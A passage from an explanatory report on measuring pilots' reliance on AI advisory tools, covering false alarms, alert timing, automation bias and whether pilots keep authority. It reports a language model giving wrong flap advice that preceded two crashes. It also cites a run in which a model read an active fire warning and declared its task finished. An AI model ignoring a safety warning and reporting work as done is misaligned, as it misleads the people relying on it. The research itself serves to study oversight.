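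The researchers then told the pilots about the engine problem and gave them an aircraft without faults for the second scenario. The wind favoured a runway that slopes uphill towards a closed canyon, while the safer runway led the other way. The G36 also needed its flaps up for this take-off, the opposite of what most pilots learn in training aircraft. Pilots had two attempts to reach 14,500 feet. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 4 of 11 (36 percent) in the language-model group.

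The first scenario shows the main weakness of advice on request, because a pilot who has not noticed the low engine speed has no reason to ask about it. In the second, nine of the eleven pilots didn't use the language model. Many users had found its answers too long. The other two got wrong information about the flaps, and both crashed. The model had apparently applied a rule that holds for most training aircraft but not for this one.

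Arnold and colleagues conclude that a naive language-model assistant can increase the number of fatal accidents. The two crashes show how that could happen, but no group flew without AI, so the study can't establish whether it did. Five of the nine pilots who ignored the model also crashed, so the two who consulted it might have crashed anyway.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups, but the gap does not show how much unprompted advice alone helped. LISA received live engine data, while the researchers gave the language model only a description of the aircraft and the route. They also built LISA from accident reports and tested it on scenarios modelled on accidents. Although they describe its use as sparing, in the second scenario it warned one pilot about the runway and then gave reminders about the propeller, flaps, climb speed, landing gear and airspeed, which is close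 to a full set of answers.

The percentages also exclude pilots who refused to fly, although refusing was a safe choice. The first result must leave out some of the LISA group, because 80 percent of the twelve pilots outside the language-model group would be 9.6 pilots.

Today's language models are much stronger than Claude 3 Opus, and one with live data could give unprompted alerts itself. It might still overlook a warning it had received. Yuan and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.7-Max read an active electrical-fire warning and submitted the task as finished on its next turn.

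### Why most alarms can be false

Neither scenario at Telluride included a flight on which the device should have given no advice. A device that advised every pilot to abandon every take-off would have scored 100 percent in the first scenario, but it would be useless in normal service, where nearly all flights are uneventful.

Suppose an event that calls for advice occurs on 1 flight in 100. A tool catches 95 percent of these events and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other flights. Over 10,000 flights:

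real alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

About five alarms in six are false, because uneventful flights outnumber eventful ones 99 to 1. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to just under 1 percent.

Suppose researchers test the same tool in a simulator and make something go wrong on half of the flights. Out of 100 flights, they can expect 47.5 real alarms and 2.5 false ones, so 95 percent of the alarms are real. Pilots in the simulator therefore have good reason to believe the tool, and a study like this can't show how pilots in service will respond after months of mostly false alarms.

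Researchers can measure the false-alarm rate without pilots by running the software on thousands of recorded ordinary flights. They can then use how often real events occur in service to work out what share of alarms would be real. If that share is low, the pilot study needs enough uneventful flights for participants to experience false alarms too.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns in *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to workload and reduce confidence, so crews may ignore a real one. A nuisance alert occurs when the system works as designed but the pilot doesn't need the warning. Ground-proximity systems can produce nuisance alerts when pilots deliberately fly low. The FAA has cautioned that pilots who switch these warnings off risk flying into the ground, especially in worsening weather, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning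 Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts*.

Fern and colleagues tested how a system designed for open airspace performed at a busy airport. Eighteen pilots landed simulated Reaper drones at Santa Rosa, California. The researchers scripted 216 conflicts with other aircraft, and 210 of them raised alerts. Another 326 encounters that they had not scripted also raised alerts, and most of these involved traffic flying a normal circuit around the airport at a safe distance.

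Pilots took an average of 33 seconds to respond to cautions and 20 seconds to respond to the more urgent warnings. In an earlier study away from airports, the averages were 18 and 10 seconds. The researchers attribute the delay mainly to excessive alerts. But two of the three groups had displays that downgraded some alerts to a less urgent level, which probably also slowed their responses.

The alerts also left too little time. The designers intended a caution to last 30 seconds before it became a warning, and agreeing a manoeuvre with air traffic control takes 10 to 15 seconds. Near the airport, cautions lasted 8 seconds on average.

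### Interrupting a busy pilot

Even a correct alert can do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. A pilot who reads about a better alternate airport in the last minute before landing may miss a radio call or drift off the approach path.

The rules for cockpit alerts rank them by urgency. In FAA (2022), a warning requires an immediate response, a caution is for conditions that the crew must know about at once but can respond to later, and an advisory is for conditions that may need a later response. Most diversion advice would be a caution or an advisory, so it could often wait. Under US Department of Transportation (2013) guidance, one spoken alert should finish before another of equal or lower urgency begins. Checklists and similar information should appear only when the crew selects them or the phase of flight requires them.

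To measure how much advice disrupts a pilot's work, researchers can give the same advice in cruise and during the approach. They can then compare the number of missed radio calls and skipped checklist items, and the time the pilot takes to resume the interrupted task.

Another approach is to measure the pilot's mental load and adjust the advice to it. *AdaptiveCoPilot* compared guidance that a language model adapted in this way with random guidance and with a checklist alone. Eight pilots used a virtual-reality cockpit of a Black Hawk helicopter, though only one of them flew Black Hawks in real life. They worked through nine preflight procedures in each condition.

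A sensor under the headset shone near-infrared light into the forehead to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Software used these readings to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or at a good level. Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, then followed 28 rules to choose the form and detail of the guidance. An overloaded pilot might see only a ghostly hand pointing at the right switch, while an underloaded pilot would also get text and speech.

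| Measure | Adapted guidance compared with checklist alone | Adapted guidance compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory at a good level | More often | More often |
| Perception at a good level | More often | Less often |
| Attention at a good level | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Errors | About 55 percent more (p = 0.02) | No significant difference |
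| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract and conclusion say that pilots finished faster with the system, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30 against the checklist alone). The evidence that errors increased is stronger. The researchers suspect that pilots became complacent and followed the guidance less carefully. If so, the pilots' mental load was more comfortable partly because they were checking less.

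The brain measurements are weaker evidence than their p-values (below 0.001) suggest. The software updated its classification ten times a second from overlapping ten-second stretches of data, so few of its many readings were independent. The researchers also lost some of the brain data from two of the eight pilots. The language model did not reliably distinguish attention from perception, so it often chose on the wrong basis.

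The experiment also did not test when to give advice. In both guided conditions, help appeared once ten seconds had passed since the pilot's last correct action. One pilot nevertheless said that "the system knew exactly when to give me the next step". Researchers therefore need to check pilots' impressions of good timing against the software's log. Because the task took place on the ground with no deadline, the results provide little evidence about how to adapt advice in an emergency.

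### Scoring early, late, missing and repeated advice

Before a study begins, researchers should set a time window for each event. The window opens when the available facts first justify the advice and closes when the time to spare reaches zero.

Early advice, given before the window opens, may be a lucky guess, or the pilot may have forgotten it by the time it matters. Raters should record whether it was still correct and still on display when the window opened, and count it as timely only if it was both.

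Advice that arrives after the window closes is late, even if the pilot manages to use it by skipping the check. Researchers also need a rule for distinguishing late advice from slow pilot responses. Mueller and colleagues did not hold pilots responsible when the first alert came 10 seconds or less before the loss of separation, and Fern and colleagues used a limit of 15 seconds. A higher limit shifts blame from the pilots to the tool or the situation, so researchers should set the limit before they see the results.

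The average time to spare can leave out events in which a tool gave no advice. Suppose one tool gives advice in all ten events, with 40 seconds to spare each time, and another gives it in only five, with 90 seconds to spare. The second tool has the better average, but it leaves the crew without help in half of the events. It is fairer to compare the share of events with timely advice, which is 100 percent for the first tool and 50 percent for the second.

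Developers can often reduce late and missing advice by making the tool alert sooner, but predictions further ahead are less reliable and tend to cause more false alarms. Lee, Park and colleagues (2016) studied such trade-offs in *Evaluating Alerting and Guidance Performance of a UAS Detect-And-Avoid System* by simulating drone traffic across the United States. They varied how early the alerts came and how long pilots took to respond, then counted correct, false and missed alerts. A developer could do the same for a diversion tool before choosing how early the alerts should come in tests with pilots.

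Repeated advice should count as one success at most, and each repetition that adds nothing should count as an interruption. Advice that stays on the screen after the problem has gone is also a fault. Under US Department of Transportation guidance, messages should appear only while the condition exists.

Repeating advice is justified when the situation has become more urgent or the pilot has not responded. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a test that resembles the last minutes of United Airlines Flight 173. An AI flight engineer has to persuade a captain to start the approach before the fuel runs out. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out that the aircraft had 5,000 pounds of fuel left and was burning 220 a minute, enough for about 23 minutes. The captain wanted another 15 minutes to prepare the cabin, so the model repeated its advice and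 added that the cabin was already ready. The captain is scripted to refuse at first and give way later only if the engineer names a deadline and addresses his worry, so a real captain might have listened sooner or not at all.

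## Telling justified reliance from over-reliance

When a tool recommends airport B in good time and the crew lands there, the pilots may have checked the runway and the wind and found the advice sound, or they may have accepted it without checking. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the pilots would have done without the advice, what they checked, and what they do when the advice is wrong.

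### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude in which a pilot expects a tool to be right and is willing to depend on it. Reliance is behaviour, such as flying to the airport the tool recommends, or no longer watching the fuel because the tool should give a warning. Trust is easier to measure because a questionnaire takes only a few minutes, but people's answers are a poor guide to what they do.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people online whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half of the guidance was wrong. Someone who ignored it would still agree with it on about 40 faces. On average, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on 50 faces, and those who said they had not used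 it agreed on 44. Pearson and colleagues suspect that some people misremembered. Others may have meant only that they always considered the guidance, even if they didn't always follow it.

Among the participants with AI guidance, those who viewed AI more favourably were somewhat worse at telling the faces apart. A trust questionnaire may therefore help explain why a pilot relied too much on a tool, but only the pilot's behaviour can establish whether that happened.

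### Errors of commission and omission

Over-reliance can cause two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong, as when a pilot accepts a recommendation of airport A despite the 150-metre stopping margin. An error of omission is missing a problem, such as the crosswind at B rising above the limit, because the tool gave no alert.

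Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed both to automation bias, in which people use automated cues instead of looking for information and thinking about it themselves. They studied it in students and professional pilots in the 1990s, in research for NASA.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

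Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked only 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But the aid helped with the other 88 events, and the average number of correct responses rose from 83.7 to 88.7:

correct responses with the aid = 83.7 + 11.2 − 6.2 = 88.7

With the aid, students gave 11.2 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and 6.2 fewer on the twelve it got wrong. They would have got 88 right by always following the aid, so their own judgement added almost nothing to the aid's.

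Participants also underestimated the tool, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Their answers to a questionnaire might have suggested that they were sceptical of it, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

In a second experiment, later published in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), 48 students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped to monitor and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The number of errors did not differ significantly between pairs and individuals. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the display made a significant difference. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer of the six wrong instructions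 (2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 after the standard training), but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed.

This is weak evidence about airline crews, who work together professionally and train to question each other. NASA ran a parallel simulation with two-person crews of pilots, who also showed the bias. But no pilots flew alone for comparison, so Skitka could not tell from the simulation whether a second pilot helps.

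In Mosier and Skitka's best-known study of professionals, published in 1998, pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits flew simulated flights that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may also be more inclined to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable made them careful. Some pilots also "remembered" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there, so interviews after a flight are an unreliable record of what a pilot checked.

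People might make errors of commission because they never look at the contrary evidence or because they see it and dismiss it. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine an emergency in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students mostly followed the source they were told was more reliable and had no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the earlier errors came from not looking at the contrary evidence. The students were only reading a scenario, but the result is a good reason to record what pilots check.

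### Why agreement is a poor measure

A high rate of agreement with the tool may only mean that the pilots would have made the same choices without it. In the 2024 diversion study, for example, nearly all the pilots chose the recommended airport after the engine failure, but the baseline group's choices suggest that most would have gone there anyway.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also measures how often people switch to the tool's answer after first choosing a different one. This measure excludes cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start, but it still counts a switch from a bad airport to a good one the same as the reverse.

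### Recording the first choice

Researchers can separate these cases if they record the pilot's first choice, the advice and the final choice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes:

| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Justified reliance on the tool |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first choice | Under-reliance |
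| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first choice | Justified self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

A diversion choice is correct if the airport is in the reference set. If the pilot's first choice and the recommended airport are both acceptable, researchers should leave the case out, because switching between them neither corrects nor introduces an error.

Suppose pilots disagree with the tool in 40 decisions. In 20 of them the pilot's first choice is wrong and the advice is right, and pilots switch in 15. In the other 20 the first choice is right and the advice is wrong, and pilots keep their choice in 8:

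take-up of good advice = 15/20 = 75%

resistance to bad advice = 8/20 = 40%

Researchers usually call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The pilots under-relied on the tool in 5 cases and over-relied on it in 12. Altogether they followed it in 27 of the 40 cases, but another group could do the same with much better results:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Took up good advice | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
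| Resisted bad advice | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| **Followed the tool** | **27 of 40** | **27 of 40** |
| **Final choice right** | **23 of 40** | **31 of 40** |

In normal service, the tool would not be wrong in half of all disagreements, but researchers can apply the two rates to a more realistic mix. In the earlier arithmetic, crews chose well in 85 cases out of 100 on their own, and the tool allowed up to 15 rescues and 10 losses. With the rates of group 1:

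good decisions with the tool = 85 + 0.75 × 15 − 0.60 × 10 = 90.25

This is hardly better than accepting all the advice, which gives 90. If the pilots resisted 80 percent of the bad advice instead of 40, the figure would rise to 94.25. The calculation assumes that pilots are as alert to errors in service as they were in the study, which is optimistic if errors are much rarer there.

Recording the first choice also shows how much room for improvement there was. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's results with the best results possible from combining their own predictions with the AI's, and with the results of using either set of predictions alone.

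The two rates do not cover cases in which the pilot's first choice and the advice are both wrong, and definitions of over-reliance disagree about these cases. Suppose a pilot wrongly chooses airport A, the tool also recommends A, and the pilot goes there. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, reports that the traditional definition counts this as over-reliance because the pilot ended up with the tool's bad answer. The definition behind the two rates leaves the case unclassified, which is more cautious because the pilot might have gone to A anyway. But the advice may also have reassured a pilot who would otherwise have kept looking, and only a comparison with pilots who had no tool could show whether it has this effect.

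Good pilots also make few wrong first choices. If 20 pilots fly four scenarios each and make the right first choice 90 percent of the time, researchers can use at most 8 of the 80 decisions to test whether pilots take up good advice. Errors of omission need a different measure because there is no advice to accept or reject. Researchers have to compare how often pilots miss the same event with and without the tool, as Skitka did.

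### Whether asking for a first choice changes the final one

A pilot who has to name an airport before seeing the advice must think more than one who opens the tool and reads the top line. The pilot may also be reluctant to give up an airport they have already named. Both effects would make over-reliance look rarer than it would be in service.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 members of the public, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. In the last case, a supposed AI gave an assessment that contradicted the witnesses. One group judged the defendant before seeing the assessment, and 66 percent (49 of 74) were right. After they saw it and could confirm or change their judgment, only 43 percent (32 of 74) were right. The other group saw the assessment before judging, and 34 percent were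 right. The difference between 43 and 34 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

Judging first therefore gave little protection here, which suggests that asking for a first judgement may not distort the final decision much. But the nine-point gap could be real, and Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier food-choice experiment in which judging first made people less likely to accept wrong advice, so it is safer to assume that the question has some effect.

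Their results also show why researchers should record the final choice and not just whether it matched the advice. Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first accepted the AI's wrong assessment. Another 32 gave a noncommittal "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. A pilot who first chose airport C might similarly settle on B after the AI recommends A.

Researchers can avoid asking pilots for a first choice by comparing separate groups with and without the tool. Suppose 16 of 20 pilots avoid airport A without the tool, and 8 of 20 avoid it when the tool recommends it. The advice has then misled about 8 pilots in 20 on balance, and no question interrupted their decisions, but the researchers can't tell which pilots were misled. A third group could name a first choice before using the tool, though this would require another 20 pilots. If its final choices resembled those of the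 other group with the tool, that would suggest that asking for a first choice did little harm.

Pilots who think aloud often reveal their first choice, and the reason for it, without being asked. But explaining a decision may make them more careful, and they tend to stop talking when they are busy, which is when over-reliance is most likely.

Logs and eye tracking can show what a pilot checked without interrupting the flight task. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) used records of what people checked on an AI-based dashboard for selecting job applicants. Those who checked more chose more suitable applicants. A similar log for a diversion tool could show whether the pilot opened the landing calculation for airport A before accepting that airport, and eye tracking could show what the pilot read on other displays. But little checking is not proof of over-reliance, because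 a pilot who landed at A last week may not need to look up its runway.

For most diversion studies, separate groups seem the best basis for the main comparison, with logs to help explain the result. Researchers could also ask pilots for their first choices in a few scenarios to estimate the two rates. If the tool shows its recommendation only after the pilot has decided, as some pilots in the 2024 study suggested, naming a first choice is part of normal use, so the objection to asking for one does not apply.

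### When following a planted error is over-reliance

Pilots who follow a planted error have over-relied on the tool only if they could have detected the flaw. Here are three ways to plant an error in the hydraulic-failure scenario:

| Planted error | What the pilot can find out | Is following it over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks A first, although its display shows a stopping margin of 150 metres | The flaw is on the screen | Yes |
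| The tool uses an old wind report for B, and the wind is now above the limit | The current wind, by radio | Only if there was time to call |
| The tool recommends C, where ice has formed on the runway since the last inspection | Nothing, because nobody has reported the ice | No |

Someone other than the designer should check that pilots can detect the flaw, since it may be obvious only to the person who planted it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports an online experiment with 260 people, some of whom got recommendations from a hiring tool that was biased against certain applicants. About 60 percent of those who got biased recommendations did not notice the bias, even when researchers asked them about it directly. As a group, they still changed the tool's scores more often than people with unbiased recommendations did. Some may have corrected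 individual scores without seeing the pattern, so researchers should look at what pilots decide as well as what they say they noticed.

For a mistake to be evidence of over-reliance, pilots without the tool must also usually avoid it. If 16 of 20 unaided pilots avoid airport A but most pilots with the tool go there, the tool is a likely reason. If only 6 of 20 unaided pilots avoid A, the scenario is hard, and going there with the tool is weak evidence of reliance. Hanover meets this condition because seven of the eight baseline pilots avoided it. A radio call would also have revealed the traffic there.

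Even then, a pilot who follows the error has not necessarily been careless. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so they had no good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted the gauges. Pilots can't assume their instruments are right, because a sensor can fail while the tool is correct. They also have limited time, and with only a minute to decide, it may be sensible to check the stopping margin and fuel at the recommended airport and trust the tool on the rest.

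Before the study, researchers should therefore ask other experienced pilots which checks they would expect a participant to make in the time available. A participant who makes those checks and still misses the flaw has relied on the tool reasonably, even though the decision was wrong. A participant who skips them has over-relied on the tool, even if its advice turns out to be right.

### How often the advice should be wrong

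If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a study with 30 pilots and four scenarios each will produce about one natural error. Researchers therefore have to plant errors, and many do so at a high rate. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, Agudo's supposed AI was wrong in a third of cases, and half of Pearson's guidance was wrong.

Frequent errors provide more data, but they also change how participants should respond to the tool. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews of older automation which concluded that an aid does more harm than good when its accuracy is below about 70 percent, at least when users have a heavy workload. Participants who realise that a tool is that unreliable should mostly ignore it.

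Researchers can test several kinds of error and still keep errors rare for each pilot. With 32 pilots and four planted errors, for example, each pilot could get five sound recommendations and then one of the errors, so eight pilots would face each error. But eight pilots are too few to say much about any single error.

### Debriefing pilots who were deceived

Researchers who plant errors in a study mislead their participants, so they should explain the deception afterwards. Pearson and colleagues told participants at the end what they had concealed and why, and offered them the chance to withdraw their data. Pilots have more at stake than online volunteers. A pilot who has just chosen an unsafe airport in the study may worry that the airline will find out, so researchers should promise before the session that individual results will not reach the employer.

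The debriefing should begin with open questions, such as how the pilot chose the airport and whether anything about the advice seemed odd. If the researcher starts by asking about the traffic at Hanover, pilots may convince themselves that they had thought of it. After the open questions, the researcher can explain the error, show where the pilot could have found the missing fact, and say whether the real tool has the same flaw, so that the pilot doesn't leave believing something false about an airport or a product.

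To protect later sessions, researchers can ask participants to keep the details to themselves, or tell them immediately that some advice was deliberately wrong and send a full account after the last session. The second option protects the data better but leaves pilots wondering what they missed. It is acceptable only if they agreed beforehand that some details would be shared later.

### Radiologists, physicians and recruiters

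Recent evidence from medicine suggests that long experience does not protect people from bad advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

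| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with them. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, and the right ones may have helped. A comparison with unaided readings of the same mammograms would show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Sánchez also points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than real systems make and that no patient depended on the readings.

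Omission errors also occur in medicine. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent without the prompts to 39 percent with them. Pilots using a diversion tool could similarly miss a hazard if they assume that an airport without a warning colour is safe.

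Under-reliance is harder to identify. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult diagnoses, those who could not scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access may have rejected good answers or prompted the model poorly. The trial did not measure which, so we don't know how much of the gap was due to under-reliance. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a stronger one would not help physicians who dismiss its advice.

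These percentages should not be applied to pilots. A radiologist can inspect the same image again, but a pilot may have to call someone to check a recommendation while the aircraft keeps moving. Pilots also usually have a colleague beside them. The older flight experiments also differ from today's cockpit because Skitka's aid only announced simple events that students could confirm at a glance. Macnamara and colleagues note that AI assistants take on judgements that experts used to make. If pilots have to repeat most of the reasoning to check the advice, they may check less than the students did.

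The evidence on prevention is more consistent across professions, though not entirely. In the recruitment study by Kupfer and colleagues, people who knew that the system could make errors checked more, but stressing people's responsibility for the decision did not increase checking. Imposed accountability did not help pilots in the 1998 study either. But Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulation experiment in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

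Training may need to cover specific errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Those who got advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who got unaltered advice. The course did not fully protect them, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it helped. Skitka's training, which explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them, reduced errors of commission among students. Researchers could test a similar briefing with pilots, as long as they also check whether it makes pilots reject good advice.

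In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Pearson and colleagues also found no significant difference between AI and human guidance. Some apparent over-reliance on AI may therefore reflect how people treat advice in general. A pilot study could test this by having a dispatcher recommend the same unsuitable airport to a separate group. If pilots followed the dispatcher just as often, changing the tool's design alone would probably not solve the problem.

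## Measuring whether the pilot keeps authority

A captain can have full legal authority over a flight and still have little influence on where it lands. If the tool recommends an airport and the crew flies there without checking the recommendation, the captain has done little more than approve it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that putting a person in charge of an AI system does not make the oversight reliable. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve a program's actions stop checking them closely. Their argument concerns AI agents in general, and a diversion tool asks for far fewer approvals than a coding assistant does. Even so, a rule giving the pilot the final decision does not show that the pilot makes it in practice.

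### Four parts of authority

Pilots have formal authority if they have the right to refuse advice, and effective authority to the extent that their own judgement determines the decision. The practical ability to refuse lies between the two, and means being able to reject the advice and do something else in the time left. The feeling of being in charge, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is the pilot's impression of all three and can be wrong.

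Suppose two captains have each accepted all 20 of the tool's recommendations. Captain X is free to refuse but would follow a bad recommendation as readily as a good one. Captain Y compares the fuel, runway and wind every time and accepts the advice because it is sound. Y has given up no authority, since agreeing with good advice is also a judgement, but the two records are identical. Researchers can tell the captains apart only by finding out what each does when the advice is bad.

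Captain Z has the hydraulic failure from the earlier example and is using a tool that leaves out any airport with a crosswind above 20 knots. The tool lists A and C but not B, where the 24-knot crosswind is within the aircraft's limit. Z rejects A, the tool's first choice, because of its short stopping margin and flies to C, which is 150 nautical miles further away than B. Although Z overruled the tool's first choice and compared the figures carefully, Z never considered B, which many captains would have chosen.

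| | X: may refuse but never does | Y: checks good advice and accepts it | Z: list leaves out a workable airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal authority** | Full | Full | Full |
| **Practical ability to refuse** | Unknown, since X has never tried | Unknown, since Y has had no reason to try | Can reject A, but can choose B only by finding it in time |
| **Effective authority** | Little | Full | Reduced |
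| **Feeling of being in charge** | Possibly strong | Probably strong | Probably strong |

### Measuring each part

Formal authority needs no experiment, because researchers can establish it from the manual and the design. For the other parts, they can combine six measures:

| Measure | What it helps to establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time and steps needed to reject advice | Practical ability to refuse | Whether the pilot would see a reason to refuse |
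| Share of bad advice rejected | Effective authority | Rejections that had nothing to do with the flaw |
| Options the pilot generated alone | Effective authority | Options the pilot considered silently |
| Ability to change the tool's criteria | Practical ability to refuse, effective authority | Whether the pilot understands the criteria |
| Reasons given afterwards | Effective authority | Whether the reasons came before or after the choice |
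| Ratings of agency | Feeling of being in charge | Any influence the pilot did not notice |

Researchers can measure how much effort it takes to refuse the tool's recommendation by telling pilots to divert to an airport that is not on its list and timing them. Because the pilots are told to refuse, the result doesn't depend on whether they want to. Suppose a pilot can accept the recommended airport with one tap, in 2 seconds, but needs nine steps and 110 seconds to dismiss it, look up another and enter the new route. A pilot with only a minute left could not refuse in practice. The test should take place while the pilot is flying and answering the radio, because the same steps are easier at a desk.

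Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes an assistant for airport controllers that can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. It comes from HAIKU, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025. With a design like this, the controller must notice the planned action, judge it and veto it before the software acts. If that takes 15 seconds and the software waits only 10, the controller can't veto the action in time.

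The share of bad advice that pilots reject is the most direct test of effective authority, and it distinguishes captain X from captain Y. But a pilot may reject a bad airport for an unrelated reason, as two baseline pilots did when they avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer. The usual planted errors also wouldn't reveal captain Z's problem, because everything on Z's list was accurate. Researchers can test for that problem by removing a good airport from the list and counting how many pilots find it anyway.

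The 2024 diversion study came close to doing this. When Hamburg closed, the tool did not recommend Berlin, although Berlin was still in the table. None of the eight pilots who got recommendations chose Berlin, while seven of the eight in the baseline group did. The red marking for Berlin's wet runway may also have put them off.

Counting the options that pilots think of themselves would show whether they depend on the tool's list. Researchers should count only options that a pilot named before seeing the advice, or that the tool did not offer. They should also judge the quality of these options, since naming three unsuitable airports is no better than naming one good one. Researchers should repeat the measurement once pilots have used the tool for some months, because a captain who finds B easily after an hour with the tool might not find it after a year of choosing from lists. Mitchell and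 colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which the more a system does, the more its operators lose the skills they need to step in.

Pilots who can change the tool's criteria have some control over the list. Captain Z could have raised the crosswind limit to 25 knots, and B would have appeared. This helps only a pilot who knows that the limit exists and what it does. Researchers can test this knowledge by asking pilots, before they change a setting, to predict how the ranking will change. They should also record why pilots change the settings, because a pilot may adjust them until the tool recommends a favourite airport.

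Pilots' explanations after the flight are easy to collect but hard to trust, because a pilot who glanced at the list and took the top airport can later read the stopping margin off the screen and give it as the reason. It is more useful to ask which new fact would have changed the decision, then present that fact in a similar scenario. If a pilot says a 30-knot crosswind would have ruled out airport B, but still accepts B in that crosswind, the stated reason did not determine the choice.

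To measure their sense of agency, pilots might rate how far they agree that they made the decision themselves and could have chosen differently. Captain Z would probably give high ratings, so these ratings cannot replace a measure of effective authority. They are still useful when compared with what pilots did. High ratings from pilots who followed bad advice suggest that the tool steers people without their noticing. Low ratings from pilots who correctly rejected bad advice may mean that rejecting the tool's advice is tiring, which could discourage them from doing so later.

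### Why many refusals prove little

Developers sometimes point to how often users override a system as evidence that people remain in control. Suppose three pilots each receive 20 recommendations, of which 16 are good and 4 are bad:

| Pilot | Good advice rejected | Bad advice rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 40% |
| 2 | 0 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 0% |

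Pilot 1 overrides the tool twice as often as pilot 2 but follows every bad recommendation. Perhaps pilot 1 dislikes unfamiliar airports and rejects them whether or not they are suitable.

The override rate also depends on how good the tool's advice is. If 15 of the 20 recommendations were bad, a pilot who caught only ten of them would have an override rate of 50 percent but would still have followed five bad recommendations. Improving the software would lower the rate without taking any authority from the pilot, and if the advice were perfect, the best possible pilot would have an override rate of zero.

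### How far a tool changes what pilots choose

Researchers can measure a tool's influence by comparing the choices of a group that had it with those of a group that did not. One simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions of choices:

influence = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

Each p is the share of pilots with the tool who chose a particular airport, and each q is the share of baseline pilots who did. The result is 0 if both groups spread their choices in the same way, and 1 if they have no airport in common. The formula halves the sum because a pilot who switches from Berlin to Hanover would otherwise count twice, once for each airport.

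The diversion study did not report this measure, so the figures here are a new calculation from its published choices. These are the choices after Hamburg closed, for pilots with recommendations only:

| Airport | Baseline share | Share with recommendations | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanover | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
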